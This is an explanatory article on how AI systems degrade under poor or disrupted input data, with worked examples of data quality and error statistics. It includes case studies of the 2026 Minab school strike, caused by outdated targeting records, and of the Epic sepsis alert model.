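# How AI systems fail when their input data is poor or their operation is disrupted, in high-stakes and time-critical use

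## How an AI system's output depends on its input data

An artificial intelligence (AI) system is software that takes in data and produces a prediction, a recommendation or an action. Hospitals use AI systems to flag patients who may be getting worse, weather services to forecast storms, armed forces to sort through possible targets, and taxi companies to drive cars. Most of these systems use machine learning, in which the software adjusts itself to a large set of examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote, as older software did.

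An AI system has access to the world only through data, which can be old, incomplete or slanted. The data can also stop arriving if a sensor, network or power supply fails. Often this does little harm. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, pointed out during the COVID-19 pandemic that machine translation and web search get a steady supply of fresh data and involve no single high-stakes decision. The harm can be greater in high-stakes systems, which Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, define by severe consequences for errors, high uncertainty or time pressure, and little chance of reversing an error.

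### The chain behind one decision

Suppose an airport runway is wet on a winter morning and its surface is at −1 °C, so ice is forming. A thermometer in the runway measures the surface temperature, and a database stores the reading with a time and a place. A model combines the reading with the forecast and the flight schedule and recommends keeping the runway open. A controller reads the recommendation and clears an aircraft to land. The chain runs from the world to a measurement, a stored record, a model, a person and an action.

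Each link receives only what the link before it passed on. If the thermometer reads 2 degrees too warm, the database holds +1 °C for a runway that is actually at −1 °C, and the model correctly calculates its output from the wrong temperature. The controller could still catch the error by looking out of the window, because that view does not depend on the thermometer.

### Training data and input data

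A model's output depends on its training data, which is the set of examples it learned from, and its input data, which is what it receives when someone uses it.

Stadelmann, Merkt and Barr (2026), in *The stochastic nature of machine learning and its implications for high-consequence AI*, describe learning as curve fitting. An engineer chooses a flexible mathematical function, and an algorithm adjusts its parameters until its predictions are close to the known outcomes. In a classification task, the result approximates p(y|x), the probability of outcome y given input x. They illustrate this with a curve fitted through eleven slightly inaccurate points from a parabola. Where the points are close together, the fitted curve follows the true one well. In a wide gap between two points, no data constrain the curve, and a very flexible function could take almost any value. The function still returns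 a value there, which looks like any other. After training, engineers normally freeze the parameters, so a deployed model stops learning.

Stadelmann and colleagues also give a clear example of an error that comes from training data. Someone asked a language model about a surgeon who cannot operate on a boy because the boy is his son. The question stated that the surgeon was the boy's father, but the model answered that the surgeon was the boy's mother. The input was correct and complete, but the model had learned from the web, where an older version of the riddle, with "mother" as the right answer, is common.

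An example of an error in input data occurred in April 2013, when hackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account to report explosions at the White House. According to CSET, the Dow Jones index fell by $136 billion, then recovered three minutes later. The full cause remains unclear, but one possible cause is trading software that rated the tweet as reliable. The Associated Press had rarely been wrong before, but no other reliable source had tweeted about an explosion, and the software apparently did not take that into account.

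Correcting the surgeon error requires retraining the model or using a different one, which nobody can arrange in the middle of an emergency. But someone can check for a false input on the spot if they have a second source and the time to consult it.

### What makes data good or bad

Data quality means how accurate, complete, current and representative data is for the decision at hand. Budach, Feuerpfeil and colleagues (2022), in *The Effects of Data Quality on Machine Learning Performance*, turn accuracy and completeness into formulas. For a table with f columns and n rows,

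completeness = 1 − (1/f) × Σ (missing values in column i / n).

Completeness is the share of a table's cells that are filled, so a table with two of its twelve cells empty has a completeness of 10/12, or 5/6. For a column of numbers, accuracy is 1 minus the ratio of the average distance from the true values to the average true value. This formula fails when the true values average zero, as temperatures can, because it then divides by zero. It also requires the true values, which a researcher who damaged the table on purpose has but an airport does not.

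A missing value is usually easier to spot than a wrong one, unless the software fills the gap with a placeholder that looks like a real reading. Budach and colleagues chose placeholders outside the normal range, such as −1 for a person's age. In a column of runway temperatures, −1 would be a dangerous placeholder because it could be a real temperature.

Currency is not among the six dimensions tested, although stale data may be the hardest fault to notice. A stale dataset can have every cell filled with a value that was correct when it was entered but no longer describes the world. Representativeness is about whether the data covers the conditions in which the system has to work. Browne and Bailey (2025), in *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty*, give the example of a vision system that learned mostly from desert terrain and then has to work in jungle. The desert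 images may all be flawless and still not cover jungle terrain.

Budach and colleagues then measured how much such faults affect algorithms that predict a category or a number. They damaged the training data, the test data (which stands in for input data in use) or both. Missing values did the most harm when they appeared only in the test data. In that case, the classifiers ended up doing worse than a rule that always picks the most common category. Damage to both sets did less harm, presumably because the algorithms had been trained on data with gaps. Inaccurate inputs caused a steadier decline. When input accuracy fell to 0.5, the simpler linear classifiers lost about 10% of their score. The experiment used ordinary tables, such as credit records and house prices, and removed values completely at random. Gaps in real data are rarely that random. A runway sensor, for example, is most likely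 to fail in the weather that makes it necessary. *The effects of data quality on machine learning performance on tabular data* (Mohammed, Budach and colleagues, 2025) is a later version of the study, published in the journal *Information Systems*.

Bias here means an error in the same direction each time, either overall or for one group. A thermometer is biased if it reads too warm every morning, or only when the sun is on it, but not if it randomly reads too warm on some mornings and too cold on others. Larwood and colleagues suggest looking for bias in a system's output by checking whether its unacceptable answers have a persistent structure, whatever the source of that structure.

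Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model receives in use and the data it was trained on. It can occur even when every input is accurate. In 2008, researchers at Google found that searches about flu tracked the spread of the illness, and the company built a model on that link. By 2013 the model was predicting twice as much flu as there was, and Google dropped it in 2015. CSET attributes the failure, as far as outsiders can tell, to changes in how people searched, some of them caused by Google's changes to its product. Searches no longer tracked flu in the same way, even though the search data was accurate.

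Poor input data can have ordinary causes. The US National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), a chapter on testing AI for the Air Force, lists dirt on a sensor and an update to the sensor's software. It also warns that a model without training data from below-freezing weather will not be accurate in such weather. Repairing a faulty sensor would not correct this second problem.

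### What processing cannot do

Processing an input cannot add information about the world that the input lacks. This result from information theory, called the data processing inequality, limits how far even a very capable model can make up for poor input.

Turgeman and Tirer (2025), in *Does the Data Processing Inequality Reflect Practice?*, state it for a chain y → x → z. Here y is the state of the world, x is the input, and z is anything that a computer works out from x without another look at y. Then

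I(x, y) ≥ I(z, y),

where I, the mutual information, measures how far knowledge of one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other. The reason is easy to see on the runway. Suppose that an icy morning and a dry one produce exactly the same input. Any model must then give both mornings the same output, or the same odds of each output if it involves chance. Training can teach the model that ice is common in January. It cannot tell the model which of these two mornings this is.

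The same limit applies to decisions. *Beyond Blackwell* (2026) states that adding noise to data ("garbling" it) cannot lower the risk of the best available decision rule. Noisier data may happen to lead to a better decision in a single case, but it cannot improve the best average result.

Yet engineers routinely clean up images and signals before passing them to a model, and this often helps. The inequality concerns an ideal classifier that knows the true probabilities, whereas a real one has to estimate them from limited examples. To explain why cleaning up the input can help, Turgeman and Tirer study a simple classifier that assigns each item to the nearer of two class averages. With ten training examples per class, 1,000 measurements per item and a signal-to-noise ratio of 1, their formula gives an error rate of about 45%. Compressing the 1,000 measurements to 100 while keeping the difference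 between the classes lowers the error rate to about 35%. With unlimited training examples, it would be about 16% in both cases. The compression helps by removing noise that a poorly trained classifier cannot handle, but it adds no information about any item, so no such compression can bring the error rate below 16%.

### Testing "garbage in, garbage out"

The limit set by the inequality depends on the information in the whole input, and a large input can hold a lot of information even when the data is dirty. The inequality therefore does not prove that garbage in means garbage out.

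Averaging more sensors reduces random error but not an error they all share. For example, if four thermometers along a runway have independent random errors with a standard deviation (roughly, a typical size) of 2 degrees, the error of their mean has a standard deviation of 2/√4 = 1 degree. With a hundred thermometers, it would be 0.2 degrees. But if a technician set all of them against the same faulty reference, so that each also reads 2 degrees too warm, the mean is biased by 2 degrees however many there are. Counting both kinds of error, the typical error of the mean is √(1² + 2²) ≈ 2.24 degrees with four thermometers and 2.01 with a hundred.

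Many real errors lie between the two extremes. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives the formula for votes that are right or wrong, and the same algebra covers thermometers. If σ is the standard deviation of one error and ρ the average correlation between any two, the variance of the mean of N readings is

(σ²/N) × (1 + (N − 1)ρ).

If the thermometers' errors are uncorrelated (ρ = 0), the standard deviation of their average shrinks towards zero as the number of thermometers, N, grows. If the errors have a correlation of ρ = 0.5 and each has a standard deviation of σ = 2 degrees, averaging four thermometers gives a standard deviation of 1.58 degrees, and adding more cannot reduce it below 1.41 degrees.

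Like instruments, language models can share errors, which makes voting among them less reliable. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested fifteen models on multiple-choice questions and had them vote. The majority was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of questions, but the models that erred picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Simply choosing more accurate models does not solve the problem, because *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that individually accurate models shared more errors, as did models from the same developer.

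There is also good evidence against the slogan "garbage in, garbage out". In *From Garbage to Gold*, Lee-St. John, Lawson and Piechowski-Jozwiak (2026) describe a system at Cleveland Clinic Abu Dhabi that predicted first strokes and heart attacks. It used several thousand error-prone entries from the records of 588,105 patients, without manual cleaning, and according to their preprint, it did significantly better than they would have expected from the standard risk model. To explain this, they distinguish predictor error, which is a wrong measurement, from structural uncertainty, which is what would remain unknown even if every measurement were perfect. For example, even perfect temperature readings don't show whether a runway is wet, so correcting them stops helping at some point, and adding an unreliable moisture sensor may help more. Their basic proof assumes that errors are independent,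 and they derive separate limits for systematic errors. They also say that equally broad but clean data would be better still.

Tahmassebpur, Bhuiyan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural networks become centroid classifiers when trained on heavily corrupted inputs*, train networks on inputs that are each more than 90% corrupted, far past the point where a person could recognise them. The networks' accuracy stays well above chance because they in effect learn the average of each class, and random corruption largely cancels out in an average. But the labels, which tell the network what each example shows, stayed intact, and accuracy that is merely well above chance would be too low for use on a runway.

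An AI system can sometimes produce good output from poor input. A model with redundant inputs can correct the reading from one thermometer that disagrees with three others, or fill a gap using neighbouring readings. It cannot correct an error that all its inputs share, and their agreement makes the wrong answer look more reliable than it is.

Independent errors are no help when a single error spoils the whole result. Stadelmann and colleagues describe an inspection system that errs on 5% of images. If an item needs thirty images and the system must get all of them right, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 78.5%, assuming the errors are independent. If they cluster on a few difficult items, fewer items go wrong.

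### When something stops working

Disruption is the loss or degradation of something a system needs to run, such as power, a network, a sensor, computing or human help. It can be hard to separate from bad data. The National Academies use one term, "AI corruption", for deliberate or accidental interference that leaves a system with missing, inaccurate or misleading results, or that degrades or denies its use. Their examples range from a break-in at a server to fog in front of a sensor. A disruption can also produce bad data. When a runway thermometer loses its connection, the database may show an empty cell, which is a visible disruption, or keep showing the last reading, which is stale data.

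Graceful degradation means that a system's performance gets worse gradually and visibly as conditions worsen. The runway system would degrade gracefully if it widened its margin of error after losing two thermometers and warned the controller after losing one more. A fallback is a person, a simpler system or a safe stop that takes over when nobody can use or trust the system. At the airport, it might be a crew that drives out to look at the surface, or a rule that closes the runway. A system may also abstain, handing over by itself when its input does not support an answer.

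The thermometer calculation also applies to fallbacks. If the backup computer shares a power supply with the main one, a power cut stops both, however reliable each is on its own.

Robustness is the ability to keep working under bad conditions. Larwood and colleagues test for it by checking whether performance degrades gracefully near or slightly beyond the limits of the conditions the system was designed for. Resilience is the ability to recover after a failure. A runway system that keeps working through a blizzard but needs two days to restart after a power cut is robust but not very resilient. The European Union's AI Act legally requires some of these properties.

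### The time to notice

All these safeguards take time. The decision window is the time between when a decision is needed and when it is too late to make one. Suppose the controller has 120 seconds to clear the aircraft or send it round again. The model answers after 5 seconds, the controller needs 25 to read and understand the answer, and the radio call and the crew's response take 50. The remaining 40 seconds are enough to check a separate thermometer, but not to carry out a ten-minute runway inspection. Even if the manual requires that inspection, it will not happen before the decision, and an inspection after the landing can only explain what went wrong.

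A faster model would save at most 5 seconds here. Inspecting the runway before the aircraft arrives would help more, as would holding the aircraft in the air if its fuel allows. The time a controller needs to read a recommendation also matters. In December 2023, an air traffic controller under heavy workload missed a chance to land an aircraft earlier after it had declared a fuel emergency. Larwood and colleagues imagined an AI scheduling aid based on that incident and traced what could go wrong with it. If the controller cannot understand a recommendation in time, it doesn't help. After several such failures, the controller may ignore the aid altogether or follow it without understanding it.

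Psychologists call people's tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking automation bias. It matters most for decision-support systems, where software analyses data and makes recommendations but a person formally decides. In a report on such systems for military commanders, CSET lists automation bias among the human biases to watch, especially under stress. Browne and Bailey write that people have both trusted military automation blindly and rejected it outright, depending on the system's presentation and the feedback it gives. This recent support, drawn from experience and reasoning, makes the risk credible but does not establish how often people under time pressure accept a wrong recommendation, or whether a warning changes that.

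The data processing inequality applies to people as well as software, so even a sceptical controller who sees only the model's recommendation can learn no more about the ice than the recommendation conveys. To detect the faulty thermometer, the controller needs a view from the window, a pilot's report or a second instrument from another maker, and enough of the 40 seconds to use it.

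## The Minab school strike: an outdated record in a fast targeting process

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war against Iran, a missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. The school building had once been part of a naval base, and the US military's target database still listed it as such. Officials who described the military's investigation to reporters said that analysts, lawyers and commanders all handled the target before the strike, with an AI system organising the material, and that none of them corrected the error.

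Almost everything the public knows about the cause comes from unnamed officials. The US Department of Defense began a full investigation in March 2026 but has not published it.

### The strike and the death toll

The provincial governor put the strike at about 10:45 a.m., around an hour after the bombing of Iran began, according to The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026). But a father told the newspaper that he reached the school at about 11:20, after a call asking parents to collect their children, and was waiting at the front door when the first explosion threw him backwards. He heard two more blasts within seconds. Both his sons, aged 7 and 8, died.

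The evidence that the missile was American is strong. Eight munitions experts watched a video of the attack and identified what appeared to be a Tomahawk, a US Navy cruise missile, hitting a building near the school. According to Just Security's legal analysis of the strike, no other country in the conflict is known to operate Tomahawks. Iran has none, although President Donald Trump suggested that it might have fired one. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026), published by Reuters, reports that an initial military inquiry had pointed to US forces by 5 March. On 11 March The New York Times (2026), citing people briefed on the inquiry, reported that officers at US Central Command (Centcom), which runs American operations in the Middle East, had created the coordinates for the strike from outdated data that the Defense Intelligence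 Agency (DIA) supplied.

Sources disagree about how many people died. In March the Post cited a toll of at least 175 from Iranian state media, and The Independent's *Old intelligence and AI?* (2026) attributed the same figure to Iran's ambassador to the United Nations. The Associated Press's *Outdated intel likely led U.S. to carry out deadly strike* (2026) reported over 165 deaths. By July, Iranian state media counted 182 dead, 168 children and 14 adults, according to Cohen's CNN report *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence*. Later American figures are lower. In a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, US senator Tim Kaine (2026) wrote of over 150 civilian deaths, most of them children. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, a Bloomberg report from October, gives more than 150 dead, including at least 123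 children. Because 123 is a minimum, it does not contradict the Iranian count of 168 children, but the gap remains unexplained.

### Why the record was wrong

Iran separated the school from the base about ten years before the strike. Between 2013 and 2016, a fence went up, the watchtowers came down and three public entrances opened, according to SAN's *Report finds targeting mistake led to US strike on Iran girls’ school*. The Post's analysis of satellite images dates the wall to 2015, and an outdoor play area is visible on Google Earth by 2017. The school was also easy to find without satellite images. Reuters found it in Iranian business listings, according to Albergotti's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (2026).

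The US military works from its own database of thousands of potential targets, which the DIA maintains. Each target has an identifying number and an agency responsible for keeping its entry up to date. A person familiar with the process told the Post that the agency responsible for the Minab site was probably either the DIA or Centcom's intelligence staff, and that the volume of data could have overwhelmed the analysts.

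One analyst noticed the change and flagged it in a digital intelligence tool in 2019, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which relays a Los Angeles Times report. But the tool was not linked to the authoritative database that the military uses to develop targets for strikes, and the note never reached the commanders. At least two intelligence databases have never been linked to the target database.

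This system centres on the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB), which dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on people entering updates by hand. The DIA plans to replace it with the more automated Machine-assisted Analytic Rapid-repository System (MARS), but the change is years behind schedule. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, pointed out long-standing deficiencies in 2020. Old entries were not unusual, and in the mid-2010s some of the target data for Syria was 10 or 20 years old. When Bloomberg asked the DIA about these problems, a spokesperson did not address them directly but said the assigned analysts did thorough work.

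The Minab entry is a clear case of stale data, so a search for empty cells or impossible values would probably have found nothing. To find the error, someone would have had to check the building again, or at least doubt the old entry enough to prompt a new check.

The missing link between databases can't be the whole explanation. The Decoder also reports that people reviewed the building several times without updating the database, and Kaine complained that the military kept revalidating the school as a legitimate target. Revalidation can make an outdated record more dangerous if it attaches a new date to an old observation.

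The age of the imagery also does not fully explain the error. The New York Times put it at seven years, according to The Decoder, which would date the images to about 2019. The wall, the separate entrances and the play area had all been there for at least two years by then, so if that figure is right, the reviewers' images probably showed them. Albergotti's account suggests that reviewers could still miss these changes because someone who believed the site was military, and did not compare the image with an older one, had little reason to doubt that belief.

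Three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's platform for developing targets contained alerts to re-verify old intelligence and that senior officials ignored them, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). Two of the three said that commanders did so for "expediency", because they did not want to delay the target lists at the start of the war, Common Dreams reports. If the sources are right, the commanders could see that the intelligence was old and went ahead anyway.

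How much the alerts could have helped depends on their number, which is not clear from the accounts. Adil Haque, a law professor at Rutgers University, said that the intelligence on many of the targets was more than a decade old. If most targets on a list carry the same alert, it does not help a commander pick out the one building that is now a school.

CNN's account of commanders bypassing alerts is hard to reconcile with Bloomberg's reconstruction of the investigation. According to The New Indian Express's summary of that reconstruction, investigators found that people had high confidence in the military classification at every stage. Both accounts could be true if those commanders were not the people who assessed the building, or if everyone trusted the entry despite its age. Sources also differ on how the building was listed. Most describe an Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps facility,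 but one person told the Post that the building was listed as a factory, and another mentioned an arms depot in the same area.

### What Maven does and what people decide

The Maven Smart System is a military planning program from Palantir, an American software company. It brings together data that staff would otherwise have to look up in separate places, including satellite images, radar and other sensor readings, reports from human sources, and logistics data. Commanders see the result on a dashboard. Large language models such as Anthropic's Claude scan and summarise documents for it, according to Albergotti.

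During the planning for Iran, Maven also suggested targets, gave their precise coordinates and ranked them by importance, the Post reported. Staff can then plan a strike in the same program, with suggestions for munitions and the amount of fuel needed. After the strike, AI tools help evaluate the result.

People make the decisions in between. Staff nominate a target, legal advisers review it, and a commander, usually a three-star officer, approves it. US doctrine also includes target vetting, an optional step that checks whether the underlying intelligence is accurate. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping this step would be unthinkable for strikes on the first day of a campaign. It remains unclear whether Centcom vetted the Minab target.

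Reviewers normally check targets again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike, Albergotti's sources said. If something looks odd, they can ask for a computer-vision program to compare old and new satellite images pixel by pixel. Nobody has established whether a reviewer asked for this comparison before the Minab strike.

Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Centcom, said in March that humans would always make the final decisions on what to shoot. He also said that AI tools could turn processes that used to take hours or even days into seconds.

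Maven was in use when the war began and helped to identify and rank targets for the campaign. No public evidence shows that it proposed the school. The United States had been preparing target lists for a war with Iran for decades, and a former senior defence official told the Post that it would be surprising if the site was not already on one. But planners also added hundreds of locations in the last weeks before the war, and the school could have been among them. It is also uncertain where the coordinates came from. The Post describes Maven as issuing coordinates for the campaign's targets, whereas The New York Times reported that Centcom officers created the ones for this strike.

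Other details that would matter just as much for judging the software are unclear: how highly Maven ranked the school, whether users could see the age of the imagery on screen, and whether the alerts that CNN described appeared in Maven or in another program. Claude's role is equally uncertain. The Decoder writes that Claude, working inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, while Albergotti describes it as a tool for summarising documents. Neither connects Claude to the school.

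The available figures on Maven's accuracy don't settle the matter. According to Pentagon data published by Bloomberg in 2024 and cited by Air Force Times, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. Its accuracy fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. These figures are old, and they measure how well software recognises objects in images, whereas the main problem at Minab was a classification already in a database.

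### People, software or both

Former military officials told Albergotti that people were to blame, specifically the thousands who gather intelligence, study satellite photographs and build target lists. Much of the evidence supports them. The site changed about ten years before the strike, and the analyst's note did not get through because nobody had connected two ordinary databases. The United States has also made this kind of mistake before. According to SAN, outdated maps and poor intelligence work led the CIA to supply wrong targeting data in 1999, resulting in an airstrike on the Chinese embassy in Belgrade that killed three people.

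Albergotti goes further and argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this error, because a closer look at the satellite images or a simple internet search could have revealed the school. This is plausible, but nobody is known to have used AI this way at Minab. Centcom did have an AI system in its targeting process, and no published account describes it flagging the school as a doubtful target. Albergotti also wrote in March, months before Bloomberg's sources described what the investigators had found.

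Those sources said that over-reliance on AI, flawed intelligence and outdated imagery had all contributed to the strike. According to Outlook India, Centcom staff relied heavily on Maven and apparently expected it to identify stale or inconsistent intelligence. This would be an unusual form of automation bias, in which people trusted the software to make a check that it may never have made. Such a belief is dangerous because it gives each reviewer a reason to check less carefully.

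It isn't clear how common the belief was. The New Indian Express attributes it only to some military personnel, and CNN's sources describe commanders who overrode a software warning, which is close to the opposite of relying on software too much. Perhaps the staff took the lack of a specific warning about the school as reassurance, while their commanders dismissed the general warnings about old data, but this is a guess without the investigators' report.

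Palantir said that others were responsible for the data and for finding flaws in the intelligence, and that nothing shows its software caused the mistake. The public evidence supports the company on the data, since the DIA maintained the database and supplied the outdated information. Its statement about finding flaws is harder to assess. If Centcom's staff thought Maven was checking for stale intelligence and Palantir thought Centcom was doing so, the check did not happen, regardless of whose job it was. Palantir also has an interest in avoiding blame, and the lack of public evidence against its software means little while the Pentagon is withholding its report.

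Blaming people does not explain why so many of them missed the error. Bloomberg's account lists intelligence personnel, imagery specialists, targeteers (who prepare targets for attack), legal advisers and commanders. Each group can do its own task correctly and still miss the error if it accepts the classification it receives. A lawyer who is told that a site is a naval facility, for example, can correctly judge that such a facility is a lawful target and still approve a strike on a school. Suppose each of the five groups has a 50% chance of catching a wrong classification. If they judge independently, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.5⁵, or about 3%. If the last four simply accept what the first group accepted, the chance is 50%, and their reviews add no protection.

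The Pentagon's civilian-harm teams helped commanders make sure that targets were really military, helped draw up lists of places not to strike, including schools, and told planners where many civilians were likely to be, according to an NPR report (Michigan Public, 2026). Hegseth had cut these teams by 90%. At Centcom the team shrank from ten people to one, and no one on it reviewed the Minab site, according to Bloomberg's sources. Someone whose job is to look for civilians seems more likely to open a public map than someone checking the coordinates of a naval base, though a full team might still have missed the school, particularly if it had started from the same database.

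### How speed multiplies old errors

US forces reportedly struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and Centcom's count had reached 5,500 by 11 March. According to Bloomberg's sources, planners had only days to assess and approve more than 1,000 targets because negotiations with Iran collapsed shortly before the war. Three people familiar with the vetting process told the Post that, at this speed and scale, older targets may not have received updated vetting.

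Some commentators conclude that AI multiplies old errors by letting armed forces act on more records in less time. A simple formula helps to test this:

expected errors = N × s × (1 − c).

Here N is the number of targets, s is the share of targets that are wrong because their records are outdated, and c is the share of those errors that checks catch. An old record can still be correct, so s is smaller than the share of old records.

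This example is hypothetical, and nobody has published the real value of s or c for Iran. Suppose a military plans to strike 1,000 targets in 24 hours, and 1% of them are wrong because of stale records. If no check catches any of these, the expected number of wrong targets is 1,000 × 0.01 = 10. At 5%, it is 50. At 0.1%, it is 1, but the chance of at least one error is still 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%, assuming the errors are independent.

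Suppose a reviewer spends 30 minutes on each target, which might be enough to find a recent image and search a public map. Checking 1,000 targets would then take 500 hours. To finish in 24 hours, the military would need at least 42 reviewers, each working one 12-hour shift. If they catch 80% of the errors, the expected number remaining falls from ten to two. A second, fully independent check of every target would bring the total to 84 reviewers and reduce the expected number of errors to 0.4.

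These are not large numbers for a major military command, but the people may be hard to find. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who led the Pentagon's original Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that targeting had declined as a career over two decades of counterterrorism. He said that even in 2017 he could barely find people to fill the jobs.

Starting earlier would reduce the number of people needed. A team of ten working 12-hour days could check 240 targets a day and finish the list in a little over four days. One person would need about 42 days. In the example, then, cutting a team from ten to one makes the difference between a check that might fit into the last days of planning and one that could not. (The actual civilian-harm team had other work, and it may never have checked every target.)

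Software could also put the riskiest targets first for review. If 200 of the 1,000 records were more than five years old, checking only those would take 100 hours, or one 12-hour shift for nine people. This saves little time if most of the list is old, as Haque's remark suggests it may have been. Reviewers would also need new information. If they only reopen the same outdated image and read the same classification, c could stay close to zero regardless of the number of reviewers.

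The formula contains no term for speed, so a military that struck the same 1,000 targets over ten days, with equally good checks, would still expect ten errors. In practice, speed makes things worse because it leaves less time for checks, which lowers c, and because more strikes take place before anyone can learn from the first mistake. At 100 targets a day, the military would expect one error on the first day. If it discovered that error overnight and paused to check the remaining 900 targets, it might avoid most of the other nine. One of CNN's sources said officials knew "within days" how the Minab mistake had happened. By then it was too late to apply the lesson to much of the campaign. US forces hit over 3,000 targets in the first days, according to a Wall Street Journal figure that The Decoder cites.

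Speed is probably only part of the explanation for the strike on the school. The building had been separate from the base for about ten years, and seven years had passed since the analyst's note. There were therefore years to correct the record before the last opportunity, the hurried final review. The Israeli military also said that the United States and Israel spent "thousands of hours" identifying targets before the war.

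If Maven reduces hours of planning to minutes, a commander can give reviewers the saved time or use it to prepare more targets. The strongest criticism of speed is therefore about how commanders used that time. Shanahan told the Post that feeding current and accurate data into a model had been the biggest challenge since the early days of Maven, and that a faster war needs checks to catch mistakes.

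### The unpublished report and the changes since

A general from outside Centcom led the investigation and submitted an initial report in April, according to members of Congress. Centcom then held on to it. A US official told CNN that the delay was necessary because the failures went back years and involved possible mistakes at several levels.

Meanwhile, other commanders had little chance to learn from the case, although US forces were still striking Iran. Centcom let only a handful of officers see what service members had said in interviews, according to Cohen's sources. The Pentagon had also not ordered the in-depth review that usually follows a notable strike, in which DIA analysts examine all the relevant imagery and intelligence. The US official said that the independent investigation was meant to replace this review, but another of Cohen's sources said that both could have gone ahead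 at the same time.

Human Rights Watch (2026) argued in March that even if the US military did not mean to hit a school, it had to take all feasible precautions to avoid harming civilians and had clearly not done so. Outlook India reports that a United Nations fact-finding mission later found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States was directly responsible for the attack, and that the US has denied the mission's claims.

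In mid-October, sources told Bloomberg that Hegseth's advisers intended to hold the report until after the November elections at the earliest. Officials described it as nearly complete, but the Pentagon said publicly that the investigation was continuing. Draft defence bills in the House and the Senate contained provisions to force the report's release. On 22 November, after the elections, the Russian news site 72news.ru (2026), summarising an article in The Atlantic, reported that the cause of the strike had still not been given.

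The US military has made some changes without the report. The Post reported in March that it was assigning more analysts to vet targets as conditions on the ground changed. In October, Centcom held a symposium with technical experts and foreign allies on reducing civilian harm, and Cooper had earlier told Congress that the command was working to improve on this. None of this shows whether Centcom has rebuilt the team it cut to one person.

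The main technical change is to Maven. Bloomberg reports that Palantir has developed functions that re-examine the intelligence behind a target for anything that could disqualify it, including inconsistencies that human reviewers might have missed. Their existence suggests that such a check was technically possible, but it doesn't establish that Palantir had a duty to provide one before the war. The EU's AI Act would not have required one either, because it exempts military systems.

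An AI check is limited by the data it receives. Software with access to both databases might have matched the analyst's 2019 note with the outdated entry and flagged the conflict to a person. With only the outdated entry, it could not have worked out that the building was now a school. Some targeting experts have suggested automatically comparing the military's records with public services such as Google Maps. Public maps contain errors too, and an unmarked building may still be a school, so a match should not count as proof that a target is military.

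The check would also need to reliably detect outdated information, which developers can test before a war. But if CNN's sources are right, the Pentagon's software already warned commanders that the intelligence was old, and they went ahead. Commanders could ignore a better warning too, unless it blocked the target until someone had looked at the building again.

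## Sepsis alerts in hospitals: models that inherit how records are made

At hundreds of American hospitals, software calculates each adult patient's risk of sepsis about every fifteen minutes and alerts staff when the score passes a set level. One of the most widely used scores, the Epic Sepsis Model, looked accurate in its developer's tests. Researchers at the University of Michigan later found that it missed two-thirds of cases, and that its predictions from before clinicians began to act were no better than chance. A revised version does better. Much of the difficulty arises because hospital records reflect what staff suspected as well as what was wrong with the patient.

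### How a patient becomes a score

Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's disordered response to an infection damages its own organs. It contributes to about one in three deaths in US hospitals (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024, *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*). Doctors treat it with antibiotics and intravenous fluids, and earlier treatment saves lives. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) cites research linking each hour of delay to a 4% increase in mortality. If that increase is relative, a four-hour delay would raise a patient's risk of dying from 15% to about 17.5%. Doctors therefore have hours to decide, which is enough time to examine a patient, but it is hard to know which patients to examine because early sepsis can look like many other illnesses.

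Epic Systems sells the software in which many US hospitals keep their patient records. It developed the first version of its model on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. That version uses logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum into a probability:

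risk = 1 / (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁x₁ + … + bₖxₖ)).

Each x is an item from the record. In sepsis models these typically include vital signs such as pulse, temperature and oxygen readings (which can be biased), laboratory results, and drugs or tests a clinician has ordered. Each b is a weight the algorithm learned from past patients. Epic's software reports the result as a score from 0 to 100. The University of Michigan's hospital, Michigan Medicine, set its alerts to go off at 6, within the range of 5 to 8 that Epic suggested.

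The first version included antibiotics as an input. Suppose an antibiotic order has a weight of 1.5 and a patient's risk is 2% before the order. The order multiplies the odds by e^1.5, or about 4.5, which raises the calculated risk to 8.4%. The patient's condition has not changed, so the increase reflects only the doctor's concern.

### Why a test result carries suspicion

A hospital laboratory measures a patient's lactate, a substance that often builds up in the blood during sepsis, only after a clinician orders the test. So having a result at all is evidence that the clinician suspected a problem, even if the result is normal. A missing result is also informative, because it often means nobody saw a reason to test.

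These gaps are not random, just as the gaps from a runway sensor that fails in bad weather are not random. In *A feature-stable and explainable machine learning framework for trustworthy decision-making*, Andrys-Ölek, Tworek and colleagues (2026) removed 10%, 20% and 30% of the values at random from the records of 568 patients whom doctors were checking for bladder cancer, to imitate patients who had not all had the same tests. But a model that copes with random gaps may still fail on patients whom nobody thought to test.

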